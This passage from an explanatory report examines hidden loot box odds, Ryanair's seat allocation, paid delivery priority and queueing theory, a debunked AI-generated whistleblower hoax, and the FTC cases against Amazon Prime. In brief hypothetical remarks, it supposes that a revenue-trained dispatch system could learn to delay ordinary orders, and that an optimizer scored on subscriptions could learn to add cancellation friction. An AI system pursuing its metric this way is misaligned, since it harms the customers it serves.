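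Later surveys found broadly similar results. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) combined the available studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Spending* and found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The link is modest, and most people who buy loot boxes are not problem gamblers. But the heaviest spenders provide much of the revenue, so a good deal of it could still come from people with a gambling problem. Park and colleagues think companies probably profit disproportionately from these people.

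Researchers disagree about why loot boxes and gambling are linked. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, people who already gamble might be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsiveness might lie behind both. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. *The Gamblers of the Future?* (Brooks and Clark, 2023) followed young adults for six months and found that, among those who did not gamble at the start, the ones who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling by the end. Existing gambling cannot explain the result for that group, but impulsiveness still could, since impulsive people might encounter loot boxes first because they are easier to get. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary people's exposure to loot boxes at random, as the puzzle game's makers varied its boards. Such an experiment would be hard to justify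 if the suspected harm is real.

Hidden changes in odds can hurt vulnerable buyers whichever explanation is right. In the table of Cube spending, halving the odds raises average spending by 40,000 won for a player who stops at 100 Cubes and by 100,000 won for one who never gives up. People who find it hard to stop are closer to the second case, so the change costs them more even if nobody targets them.

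### Rules on publishing the odds

Publishing the odds would have undermined the scheme that the KFTC described, if the figures were true and players saw them. China and Taiwan require publication by law, while many other countries leave it to the industry. *What Are the Odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain and found that only 64% of those with loot boxes published the odds, although industry rules required it. In an earlier study of China, the figure was 95.6%.

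South Korea's experience since it made publication compulsory is less encouraging. *GRAC Steps Up Enforcement Against Overseas Game Companies* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Yoon & Yang, cites figures from the country's games regulator showing that the share of overseas companies breaking the rules rose from 67% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. Companies must publish each item's odds on their website, to four decimal places, so some offenders had published the odds in the wrong place or with too little detail. Complete failure to publish made up 14% of violations, and partial failure another 40%.

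A published figure may also be false. In April 2025 the KFTC sanctioned two more companies, Gravity and Wemade. Gravity had misstated or omitted item odds in Ragnarok Online for seven years. The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 7 Years of Manipulating Probability-Based Items* reports that the fine was 5 million won, a few thousand dollars. Compliance studies that check whether a company has posted its odds would miss false figures, because finding them requires many recorded draws or access to the company's logs.

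Since August 2025, Korean law has let players who sue over random items claim up to three times their losses, and it has reversed the burden of proof. Yoon & Yang's *Punitive Damages and Other Special Legal Provisions for Litigation* (2025) describes both changes. The reversed burden of proof may matter more for hidden odds, because the company has the records that a player would otherwise need.

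### Odds that depend on the buyer

There is no public evidence that Nexon gave different buyers different odds. The changes the KFTC described applied to everyone, and in March 2021 Nexon said that a character's job did not affect the odds of particular bonuses. The other Korean cases and the loot box studies also don't show any company adjusting odds based on what it knows about a buyer. The closest evidence is Kabam's patent on using purchase history to set the odds of a mystery box, but the patent does not show that Kabam ever did this.

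Odds can still vary with a buyer's own draws. Many games raise the odds after a run of failures. The KFTC fined the operator of Grand Chase Classic over an item that gave buyers no chance of winning before the third draw, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Zero Winning Probability Until 3rd Draw'*. These rules are fixed and the same for everyone, so players can discover them by comparing results.

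Pooling results would work much less well if odds varied from person to person. Suppose a company advertises odds of 1% but gives half its buyers 1.5% and the other half 0.5%. If both halves contribute equally many draws, the pooled results match the advertised 1%, even though buyers with the better odds need 67 Cubes on average and the others need 200. To find the difference, players would have to guess how the company decided who got which odds, then sort their results the same way.

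Korea's games regulator requires companies using such systems to publish the rule if the odds follow a fixed one, and to show each user's odds in real time if they depend on that user's characteristics. A buyer in the half with lower odds would then see 0.5% before paying, but would still have to compare screens with someone in the other half to discover that their odds were three times as high.

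## Ryanair's seat allocation and what a statistical test can show

In the summer of 2017, couples and families flying with Ryanair, Europe's biggest budget airline, began complaining about being seated many rows apart, even on flights with plenty of empty seats. Ryanair lets people choose their seats for a fee, which then started at €2, and says it gives everyone else a random seat for free. The separated passengers had not paid the fee, and they said this had not happened to them before. They suspected that Ryanair was splitting them up so that they would pay to sit together. A handful of complaints grew into thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Ryanair seating policy under spotlight again as UK authorities investigate*. Ryanair denied that it had changed how it allocated seats.

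The obstacle in Ryanair's case is being seated apart from one's companions, and passengers can pay to avoid it by reserving seats. They can see from their boarding passes that they have been separated, but they cannot see the rule that assigned their seats.

### Sixteen middle seats

The BBC consumer programme Watchdog sent four people on each of four Ryanair flights without paying to reserve seats. All sixteen got middle seats. Aviation24.be's *Random seat allocation policy under pressure* reports that, according to Watchdog, online seat charts had shown plenty of room for each group to sit together. The programme asked Jennifer Rogers, director of statistical consultancy at Oxford University, how likely it was that all sixteen would get middle seats by chance. Oxford University published her answer, which was about 1 in 540 million.

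Her calculation starts from the seats that were still free when each group checked in. On the flight from Manchester to Dublin, 65 seats were free and 15 of them were middle seats, according to Paris (2017), who covered the test for The Telegraph. If the airline picks each seat at random from those still free, the chance that all four people get middle seats is

15/65 × 14/64 × 13/63 × 12/62 ≈ 0.002,

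or about 1 in 500. Rogers did the same for the other three flights, where the odds must have averaged roughly 1 in 100, and multiplied the four results together.

Ryanair first replied, in a statement quoted in the Irish Times' *Ryanair seating allocation continues to prompt reader rage*, that more and more passengers were reserving seats and that they overwhelmingly chose windows and aisles, which left middle seats for everyone else. This does not explain the result, because Rogers counted only seats that nobody had taken. On the Dublin flight, 50 of the 65 free seats were windows or aisles. Middle seats make up a third of a Ryanair cabin but less than a quarter of those free seats, so they had been filling faster than windows and aisles.

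The airline's marketing chief, Kenny Jacobs, then gave Paris a better explanation. He said Ryanair kept window and aisle seats for customers who would pay for them and allocated the remaining seats at random. *Ryanair's paid-for seating policy puts profits before passenger safety* (2019), an article from the British consumer organization Which?, treats this as an admission.

### The hypothesis that the odds reject

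A significance test calculates how likely a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if a *null hypothesis*, an assumption about how the data arose, were true. Rogers's null hypothesis was that Ryanair assigns non-paying passengers seats at random from all the free ones. Odds of 1 in 540 million are overwhelming evidence against it.

These are the odds of getting sixteen middle seats if Ryanair allocates seats at random from all those free, not the odds that it is innocent of splitting up groups. The null hypothesis does not involve groups, so the odds would be the same for sixteen strangers travelling alone who all got middle seats. If Ryanair holds back windows and aisles from everyone who has not paid, one would expect sixteen middle seats, as long as enough are free. The same is true if Ryanair does this only to groups. The test provides very strong evidence for either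 explanation over a random draw, but no evidence for one over the other.

A random draw would rarely have kept groups together. On Ryanair's 189-seat planes, a couple given two random seats in an empty cabin would be next to each other or directly across the aisle less than 1% of the time. Passengers remembered usually sitting together before, which is hard to reconcile with Ryanair's statement that allocation had always been random. If they remembered correctly, the earlier system must have kept bookings together to some extent. But they may have remembered the flights on which they sat together better than the flights on which they were separated.

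### Four rules in a small cabin

A four-row cabin shows how different rules can produce the same complaint. Each row has six seats, with A, B and C on one side of the aisle and D, E and F on the other. No two middle seats (B and E) are next to each other, so any group given only middle seats is separated.

The table compares four possible rules for seating passengers who have not paid to choose a seat, when all 24 seats are available. A couple counts as together if they sit side by side or directly across the aisle.

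| Rule | Couple sits together | Both get middle seats | A lone traveller gets a middle seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any free seat, at random | 7% | 10% | 33% |
| Middle seats first, for everyone | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Any free seats, but never together for a group | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| Middle seats for groups, any free seat for lone travellers | 0% | 100% | 33% |

The second, third and fourth rules all separate every couple, but only the third and fourth use information about groups. Watchdog's result counts against the third rule almost as strongly as against the first, because an airline that only wanted to keep companions apart could do so without using middle seats. The result is consistent with both the second and fourth rules.

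Lone travellers could distinguish between those two. Suppose five people travelling alone check in for five different flights, each with the same free seats as the one to Dublin. Under the fourth rule, all five would get middle seats only about once in 1,500 attempts. Under the second, they always would. An investigator would have to record the free seats just before each check-in, as Rogers did, because five middle seats would mean little if hardly anything else was left. (A paired-account test, which sends matched users through the same system, follows the same logic.)

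Ryanair might also use the second rule until the middle seats run out and then keep groups apart. To detect this, an investigator would look at late check-ins. Suppose the only seats left in the small cabin are 1C, 1D, 2C, 2D, 3A and 4F. Two of the 15 possible pairs are directly across the aisle from each other, so a random draw would put a couple together 13% of the time. If thirty couples checked in under these conditions, random draws from the remaining seats would separate all of them only about 1.4% of the time, so that result would cast doubt on the null hypothesis. On a real plane with dozens of window and aisle seats left, the chance of sitting together might be only 1%, and the test would need about 300 couples to be reasonably convincing.

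An airline that was deliberately separating groups would probably seat companions further apart than chance would. Rogers found that members of a group sat an average of 10 rows apart, compared with about 11 for two middle seats picked at random from a 32-row cabin. Chance could also explain the two flights on which people sat 26 rows from a companion, because if four people get random middle seats in such a cabin, two of them will be at least that far apart about a fifth of the time. Rogers told Paris that she thought the rows were random and that passengers got middle seats first.

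The distances come from only thirteen groups, the four from Watchdog and nine others. Rogers had data on 26 people from those nine, and 21 of them had middle seats. All 26 had been separated from their companions, so their data cannot show how often separation happens.

### Whether holding seats back is a way to sell them

If Ryanair treats every non-paying passenger alike, the accusation that it targets groups is wrong. But it could still have adopted that policy because separating groups sells seats. It would then be creating an obstacle and selling its removal, even though the policy ignores who is travelling together.

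According to Jacobs, Ryanair was holding back window and aisle seats to sell later. Some people checked in up to four days before departure, while many of those who reserved seats did so only in the last 24 hours. With 97% of its seats filled, Ryanair would have had few window and aisle seats left to sell if it had given them away early. That is a reasonable commercial motive, and somebody has to sit in the middle seats of a full plane. But separating people who travel together is easier to avoid. An airline can give a couple a middle seat and the aisle seat beside it for free, although it then has one less aisle seat to sell. If Ryanair made free seating worse so that more people would pay, free seats would be a kind of damaged goods.

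A sale-off comparison would help here. If Ryanair stopped selling reserved seats, it would no longer need to save windows and aisles for paying customers, and we could see whether it seated companions together. Comparing Ryanair with other airlines is a rough substitute. EasyJet also sells seats, but says its software tries to seat families together when they have not paid.

Jacobs also said that Ryanair's algorithm "changes on each flight and each route" depending on demand for reserved seats. The system therefore adapts to sales in some way, but there is no public evidence that it learned to separate groups or adjusts to individual passengers. Ryanair has become more open about what random seating is likely to mean for passengers. The Independent's *Can you get a better Ryanair seat if you check in later?* describes a booking page that illustrates random seating with rolling dice and warns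 that a middle seat is likely.

### The Civil Aviation Authority's review

In February 2018 the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, announced a review of airline seating. Its chief executive, Andrew Haines, said the review would examine whether airlines were splitting up groups that could have sat together. The CAA's *Paid-for allocated seating in aviation* (2018) is based partly on a survey of 4,296 people who had booked and taken a flight with a group in the previous year.

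The survey's headline figure was the 18% who had not paid and were separated. *Airlines investigated over claims they intentionally split up groups* (Calder, 2018) presents this as the share of non-paying passengers, but YouGov, which ran the survey, gives 25% for groups that did not pay. The figures agree if the 18% refers to all groups. The other 82% then sat together, and YouGov found that 34% of those had paid to do so, which is 28% of all groups. That leaves 72% who did not pay, and the 18% who were separated are a quarter of them, matching YouGov's 25%.

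Ryanair's reported separation rate was 35%, much higher than those of the other large airlines, which ranged from 12% at Flybe and TUI to 22% at Emirates. This appears to be a share of all groups, so the rate among Ryanair groups that did not pay was probably higher. If Ryanair groups paid as often as average, it would be nearly half. Even that is lower than expected, since either a random draw or a middle-seats-first rule would separate almost every group. Perhaps more of Ryanair's customers paid, or swapped seats on board. Some had also flown before the summer of 2017.

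The CAA estimated that British passengers spent between £160 million and £390 million a year choosing seats, and that £74 million to £175 million of this was unnecessary because the buyers would have sat together anyway. It based the second range on people who knew about paid seats before check-in and did not buy one, 73% of whom sat together. It assumed that the same would have been true of buyers, except for the 38% who paid after learning that they had been split up. Applying the 73% to the remaining 62% of buyers gives 45%, the share of purchases that the CAA counted as unnecessary.

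This estimate is rough because people who pay may tend to fly with airlines that separate groups more often, in which case fewer of the purchases were unnecessary. The CAA also accepts that some buyers value certainty, as people do when they buy insurance and never make a claim.

Of those who paid, 61% said they did not want to risk being apart. *UK aviation regulator reviews airline seating policies* (Creedy, 2018) reports Haines's conclusion that uncertainty about being split up drove people to pay. Suppose a couple would give £40 to avoid sitting apart, and reserving two seats costs £10. Paying makes sense if the chance of separation is above 25%. On an airline where it is 15%, a couple who knew this would not pay, but a couple who guessed 50% would. An airline can therefore profit from the fear of separation without separating anyone more often, and one that rarely splits up groups has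 a reason not to advertise it. Secrecy here can hide odds that are better than customers believe, whereas in MapleStory it hid odds that were worse.

The CAA found that when airlines sold seats, they did not appear to tell customers the chance of sitting together, so it published the survey's figures for each airline on its own website.

The CAA did not settle the original accusation. Ten airlines answered its questions about seating. One said it assigned seats at random, another said it did not purposely split groups up, and the rest said they tried to seat all groups, or certain kinds of group, together. The CAA did not examine how their algorithms were set up. It warned of an emerging risk that airlines could use algorithms to "scramble seating" for passengers who seemed more willing to pay to sit together, but did not accuse any airline of doing so. It added that using an algorithm is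 no defence against a breach of the law, even an inadvertent one, which would matter if a system had learned the practice without anyone intending it.

### The investigation of family seat fees

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, opened an investigation of Ryanair on 10 June 2026. The investigation concerns a compulsory fee for parents, not how Ryanair allocates free seats, according to the CMA's public case page, *Ryanair* (2026). Ryanair's terms required at least one adult travelling with children aged 2 to 11 to reserve a seat, typically for about £8 each way. The children then got seats nearby at no extra cost.

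The CMA is examining whether this term was unfair and whether Ryanair included the fee in the first price customers saw. In its press release, the CMA also asks whether parents were paying for Ryanair to meet its own obligations on child safety and disability. The CMA doesn't need evidence about an algorithm or its purpose to answer these questions, because Ryanair wrote the requirement into its contract.

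Ryanair replied, in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that its policy "fully complies with all relevant laws and regulations". It said it charged nothing for children to sit beside a parent, since the adult paid for one reserved seat like anyone else and could reserve up to four more for children for free. That describes the price correctly, but these parents had to reserve a seat, which was optional for other adults.

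Ryanair dropped the requirement on 25 June (Baker, 2026, *Ryanair ‘reluctantly’ lets parents sit next to their children for free*). Parents can now take free seats at the back of the plane with their children beside them. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, said that these families might not learn where they would sit until check-in, and that the change would not affect revenue (The Connexion, *Ryanair reluctantly drops family seating charge after regulatory pressure*). He could be right about revenue if enough parents keep paying to know their seats in advance.

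The CMA kept the case open because families had already paid the fee. In August, Ryanair asked the High Court for permission to challenge the legality of the CMA's notices demanding information. The court refused to suspend Ryanair's duty to comply in the meantime and scheduled a hearing for 24 to 26 November. The CMA has not found that Ryanair broke the law, and it scheduled its next update for December 2026.

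## Paid priority in delivery apps and the false whistleblower of January 2026

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at a large food delivery company. *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim that a major delivery app gives drivers* (Pringle, 2026) reports the user's allegation that the company had not made paid priority orders any faster, but had delayed ordinary orders by five to ten minutes so that priority seemed quick by comparison. This would be a clear case of creating an obstacle and selling its removal, but the evidence the user offered was fake.

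The post did not name the company. It also alleged that the company gave couriers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid jobs from those who seemed to need money most. The post received more than 80,000 upvotes in four days, according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026), and a screenshot of it on X drew over 36 million views.

### How the evidence fell apart

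Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user and described the exchange in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The user sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page document marked "Confidential" about the system behind the desperation score. Its charts and formulas fooled Newton at first. He uploaded the badge photo to Google's Gemini, which can detect a watermark that Google embeds in images made with its AI. The watermark showed that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation.

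The case against the document rests on its content, because no watermark identified it as AI-generated. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company pointed out mistakes in it and told Newton that companies do not write this way. Although it was supposedly a technical paper about one system, it supported every other claim in the post, including some about evading regulators. It also proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. Newton concluded that the document, too, was AI-generated.

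The evidence about the post itself is weaker. The Verge ran its text through eight AI tools, and Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes the results. Five tools rated the text as probably AI-generated, two rated it as human-written, and one was inconclusive.

DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, wrote on X that the post was not about his company and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. In a longer rebuttal, DoorDash (2026) said that its paid Express option gives an order priority and keeps it separate from other orders. Uber and Grubhub also said the claims did not apply to them, according to Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve*. In the same article, Harry Campbell, founder of the website The Rideshare Guy, says the claim about priority is verifiably false, noting that customers who pay get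 their food first when a courier carries several orders.

Campbell's point does not rule out deliberate delays, because an app could drop off priority orders first and still hold back ordinary ones. DoorDash's rebuttal gave no delivery times that an outsider could check. Newton's work removed the reason to believe this accusation but did not show how any app treats ordinary orders. To find out, one would first need to know how long those orders would take if the app sold priority honestly.

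### What honest priority does to everyone else

In a priority queue, paying customers go ahead of the others. Suppose a single server takes 1 unit of time per customer on average, and customers arrive at random. In each unit of time, an average of 0.2 paying customers and 0.6 others arrive, which keeps the server busy 80% of the time. If the server takes people in order of arrival, everyone waits 4 units on average. If paying customers go first, without interrupting anyone already being served, they wait 1 unit on average and the others wait 5.

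The others therefore wait longer without any sabotage. If a unit is five minutes, their average wait has risen from 20 minutes to 25. That increase is within the range the Reddit user alleged, and a customer who noticed it could easily think it was deliberate.

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that such gains and losses must balance. For each group of customers, let ρ be the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time, and *W* the average wait. The sum of ρ*W* over all groups is the same whatever order the server takes them in. In the example,

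0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

To see why, suppose two neighbours in a queue swap places and each needs five minutes of service. One waits five minutes less and the other five minutes more. If their service times differ, the changes still cancel when each customer's wait is multiplied by their own service time.

According to *Queue with priorities* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the law holds only if the server is never idle while someone is waiting, and the order of service does not affect when customers arrive or how long serving them takes. A company that deliberately holds orders back breaks the first condition. If ordinary customers in the example waited 7 units, the sum would be 4.4 instead of 3.2. Dividing the excess of 1.2 by the 0.6 ordinary customers who arrive per unit of time gives 2 units of manufactured delay for each of them.

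An ordinary customer's wait reveals manufactured delay by itself only if it exceeds 5, but comparing it with the payers' wait can reveal more. Suppose the company gives payers a weaker advantage, so that they wait 2.5 units. Ordinary customers should then wait 4.5. If the company holds their orders until they wait 5, that wait alone could pass for the normal effect of full priority, but the weighted sum of the two waits is 3.5, which is too high.

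The threshold of 5 also depends on how much service times vary. The example assumes an exponential distribution, in which many services are short and a few are very long. If every service took exactly 1 unit, all the waits would halve. Ordinary customers would then wait only 2.5 units under honest priority, so an observed wait of 4 would be suspicious.

The number of people who pay matters too. The table keeps total arrivals at 0.8 and changes only the share who buy priority.

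| Paying arrivals | Other arrivals | Payers wait | Others wait | Time saved by paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1⅓ | 6⅔ | 5⅓ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 | no one left | none |

As more people pay, the ordinary wait gets longer, and the remaining customers have more reason to pay. When everyone pays, they all wait 4 units, as they did when priority was not for sale. A company could therefore make ordinary service much worse by promoting priority well, without holding back any orders.

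### When a seller gains by adding delay

Holding orders back can still be profitable. Afèche (2013), in *Incentive-Compatible Revenue Management in Queueing Systems*, studied a seller who cannot tell patient customers from impatient ones. The seller minimizes the total cost of waiting by first serving the customers whose waiting costs most relative to the time they take to serve, but this order does not always maximize revenue. The seller may earn more by serving impatient customers first and artificially lengthening the wait for patient ones, a practice called strategic delay. The reasoning is the same as for the third-class carriages without roofs.

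An invented example shows how this works, with customers like those modeled in a later paper, *Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control for Service Systems*. An app can deliver a meal in 20 minutes. Half of its 100 customers are impatient and the other half are patient. An impatient customer would value instant delivery at $11 and loses 30 cents of that value for each minute of waiting. A patient customer would value it at $5 and loses 10 cents a minute. Delivery in 20 minutes is therefore worth $5 to an impatient customer and $3 to a patient one, while delivery in 30 minutes is worth $2 to both.

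| What the app offers | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for everyone | $3 | $300 |
| 20 minutes, priced for impatient customers only | $5 | $250 |
| A choice of 20 or 30 minutes | $5 or $2 | $350 |

With the third offer, the app makes patient customers wait 30 minutes even though it could deliver every meal in 20. An impatient customer gains nothing by choosing the slow option, so the app can charge the full $5 for the fast one. The company earns $50 more than it would by charging everyone $3, and impatient customers together lose $100. The remaining $50 is the value of patient customers' wasted time.

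Each minute of added delay costs the company 10 cents per patient customer, because the slow option is worth less, but lets it charge each impatient customer 20 cents more. With these numbers, adding delay is profitable only if more than a third of customers are impatient. The app must also be able to deliver in under 30 minutes without the added delay, since on a busy evening the slow option may already be slow enough.

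Afèche's general conditions likewise concern prices, waiting times and the sizes of the two groups. Strategic delay is best in some cases when capacity is fairly plentiful, and in others when it is scarce. In the model in *Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control for Service Systems*, the seller can change its offers as the queue changes, and strategic delay raises revenue only when the queue is short. In simulations of the basic version of that model, allowing such delay raised revenue by 11% on average and by 49% at most. In *Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Large-Scale Queueing Systems*, strategic delay adds substantial waiting when the seller has unused capacity or offers at least three levels of service.

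Many apps charge extra for priority delivery but not for standard speed. *Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) analyses a seller that offers paid priority alongside a free regular service, and finds that revenue rises as the wait for the free service gets longer. These results are theoretical. The example assumes that a patient customer can't order elsewhere, though a real app has rivals, and that food doesn't get cold during the wait.

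The theory suggests looking at quiet periods, when ordinary orders in an honest queue speed up. In *Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control for Service Systems*, the best delayed time is fixed, however short the queue is. An app following that policy would still take about 30 minutes to deliver ordinary orders on a quiet afternoon, while paid orders arrived much sooner. (Cooking also sets a minimum time, but it applies to paid orders too.) A dispatch system that learns from revenue could learn this policy if it held a few ordinary orders at quiet times and more customers then paid for priority.

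### Why real deliveries are harder to judge

A delivery app has many couriers, and according to Virtamo's lecture notes *Priority queues*, the single-server analysis does not extend easily to several servers. The exceptions are special cases, such as exponential service times with the same average for every group. The formulas also describe long-run averages at steady arrival rates, but demand changes by the hour, so an auditor who compared Friday dinners with Tuesday lunches would mostly be measuring differences in demand.

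Batching, in which one courier carries several orders on a trip, further complicates detection. A courier may wait at a restaurant for a second meal, which saves a trip but delays the first order for a reason unrelated to selling priority. Paid orders that travel alone also use extra capacity. Suppose a courier can deliver two meals in one 30-minute trip but needs 20 minutes for each one separately. Delivering them separately takes 10 more minutes of courier time, so other customers may wait longer than Kleinrock's law would predict, even if the app isn't deliberately delaying their orders.

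Even comparing waits with and without priority on sale could mislead an auditor. In the honest queue, ordinary customers wait 5 units when priority is on sale and 4 when it is not, so their wait falls when sales stop even though the company was adding no delay. The auditor should look at the average wait across all customers, which stays at 4. If the company had been delaying ordinary orders so that they waited 7 units, the overall average would be 5.5 while priority was on sale and would fall to 4 afterwards. On a real app, the auditor would still have to allow for hurried customers who order elsewhere when they cannot buy priority.

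Customers have since sued over paid priority, but with a different complaint. In *Wright v. Uber Technologies*, filed in July 2026, Hassan Wright says he paid Uber Eats $1.49 for delivery advertised as "direct to you", but the courier delivered another order first. Mira and Stone (2026) note in *Why the Uber Eats Priority Fee Lawsuit Is Really About Delivery Technology* that Uber promises only, on its help page, that a priority order will be the first one dropped off in a batch. Wright's lawyers also allege that Uber never tells couriers which orders are priority, according to Singleton Schreiber's *Class Action Alleges Uber Eats Misled Millions of Customers with a Sham*. Levine (2026) reports in *Uber Eats Sued Over “Direct to You” Priority Fee* that no court had certified the case as a class action by late September.

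*Lyft Lawsuit Claims ‘Priority Pickup’ Option, Despite Cost, Does Not Guarantee Faster* describes a January lawsuit alleging that Lyft's Priority Pickup, which costs about $3 extra, often takes as long as a standard ride or longer. The allegations are unproven, and they are that the paid option doesn't work, not that Lyft slowed ordinary rides to sell it. They fit poorly with the Reddit user's story, because a company would slow ordinary service to make the paid option noticeably faster, and the plaintiff says it often isn't. Lyft also openly sells a slower, cheaper ride called Wait & Save, so customers can see that they are trading time for money.

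Delivery companies already hold much of the data an auditor would need. Mira and Stone list the times when the app accepts an order, the restaurant marks it ready, and the courier arrives, collects it and delivers it, along with the sequence of orders assigned to each courier. An auditor would also want to know which couriers were free nearby, which jobs they declined, and what waiting times the app showed customers before they decided whether to pay for priority. The strongest evidence would be non-priority meals that sat ready while free couriers waited nearby, with no later batch to explain the delay, especially if this happened more often where priority sold well.

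Customers see little of this. They could place matched orders from the same address, one with priority and one without, but the priority order would arrive sooner even if the company never deliberately delayed the other. The plaintiffs in the EA case had to question the company's engineers. Regulators can demand data, but companies don't always hand it over promptly. In a separate case about Uber's subscription service, a judge said the company had been "in nonstop violation" of an April deadline for giving data to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*.

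In its *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services* (2026), the FTC also asked the public for research or data on how delivery fees relate to speed, including for priority options. Because this was an invitation to comment, no company was obliged to open its dispatch records.

### What a leaked document can prove

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found an 18-page technical document credible largely because it would have taken so long to write. AI can now produce one in minutes, so length and technical detail are much weaker signs that a leak is real. *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026) reports that some news outlets had lent the claims credibility before journalists exposed the evidence as fake. The watermark test caught the fake badge because the forger had used Google's AI. A badge made with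 a tool that leaves no watermark would have passed.

A document's source and whether anyone can confirm it matter more. The Korea Fair Trade Commission also relied on internal documents in the MapleStory case, but it read them as part of an official investigation, and Nexon could dispute their meaning in court. Newton had only an anonymous sender, who could not name any current or former colleague to help explain the document. Forgeries like this one may also help companies dismiss genuine leaks.

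The fake was suspicious partly because it explained so much. The former engineer told Newton that companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, rather than writing out plans to exploit people. Genuine evidence of a learned strategy might be even harder to recognize. It could be a one-page report that a new version of the dispatch software had increased revenue from priority fees, with no mention that ordinary orders had slowed, because nobody had measured their delivery times.

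## The US Federal Trade Commission against Amazon Prime and Genshin Impact

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused it of signing people up for its Prime subscription without their consent and making the subscription hard to cancel. The FTC's evidence included memos in which Amazon staff described the problem, the kind of evidence that the delivery app hoaxer had tried to fake. In January 2025, the FTC had also reached a $20 million settlement with the company behind the game Genshin Impact, partly over how it sold loot boxes.

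The FTC did not accuse either company of letting a learning system choose these practices. Some of its claims rested on what customers saw on their screens, which an investigator could record whether a person or a learning system had designed it. Other claims depended on what people at the company knew.

### Deception, unfairness and subscriptions

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

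A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. The FTC then has to show three things:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

This definition does not mention intent either.

A separate law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. A subscription that renews until the customer cancels is the usual example. The seller must clearly disclose the important terms before collecting the customer's billing information, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA would not cover a puzzle game's sale of five extra moves for a dollar, because each purchase is separate,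 but it would cover a monthly pass with unlimited moves.

### The page before the checkout

Prime gives subscribers faster free delivery, streaming video and other services for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. It brings in about $25 billion a year in fees, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023). Shoppers who did not subscribe saw at least one offer for Prime before they could place an order. In a 2018 version, a large orange button was labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial, which became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled.

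To refuse Prime, the shopper had to find a small blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal appeared only in small print at the bottom of the page. Anyone who pressed the orange button joined Prime, even if they then abandoned their order. According to Courthouse News, the FTC argued that shoppers had difficulty finding the option to buy without a subscription.

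The page fits better under the broader term *dark pattern*, an interface design that steers users into choices they would not make if they saw the choice plainly. The page does add friction that Prime removes, since subscribers no longer see the offer, but hardly anyone would join just to avoid one page. The FTC's main complaint was that many people did not know they had joined.

Amazon also personalized the page using information such as a customer's earlier dealings with Amazon and the items in the shopping cart, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025). The judge did not discuss whether people or a learning system chose which version a customer saw, and his rulings did not depend on it. Wording that was accurate for one customer could also mislead another. In one of the FTC's examples, Amazon told shoppers that they would save money by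 joining, even if their orders already qualified for free shipping.

### Iliad

Amazon's staff called the online cancellation process Iliad, which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. Amazon introduced it in 2016 and kept it largely unchanged in the United States until the spring of 2023. By the FTC's count, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, while joining took one or two clicks.

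A subscriber first had to find the membership page and open a menu with a button marked "End Membership". This button did not end the membership but opened three more pages:

1. The first page displayed the benefits the subscriber had used, with links to start shopping or watching.
2. The next page offered other payment plans, including discounts for students and people receiving government assistance.
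3. The last page had five choices, including pausing the membership and getting a reminder later. Only the final one ended it immediately. (Another stopped it from renewing at the end of the billing period.)

Many of the links in Amazon Prime's cancellation process took subscribers out of it without cancelling their subscription. On a phone, subscribers had to go through at least eight pages to cancel.

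Parts of the cancellation process could be useful. A student leaving because of the price, for example, might welcome a discount. Amazon produced evidence that customers could find and complete the process, and that other subscription services had similar ones. The FTC responded with evidence about people who started to cancel but neither finished nor pressed a button to keep their membership. Many of them used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days, though someone persuaded by the offers would probably have used the service in that time.

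Amazon's Iliad cancellation process made money from people who gave up on cancelling and kept paying. It is not strictly a friction-then-sell strategy, because Amazon did not sell a quicker way to cancel. But an optimizer could learn to build this kind of obstacle even more easily than a hard game level. A game that gets too hard loses players, whereas friction on cancelling affects people who are already leaving, so the company risks little of their future revenue by adding more. The main risks are complaints, damage to its reputation and legal trouble, which are left out when the optimizer is scored on next month's subscriptions.

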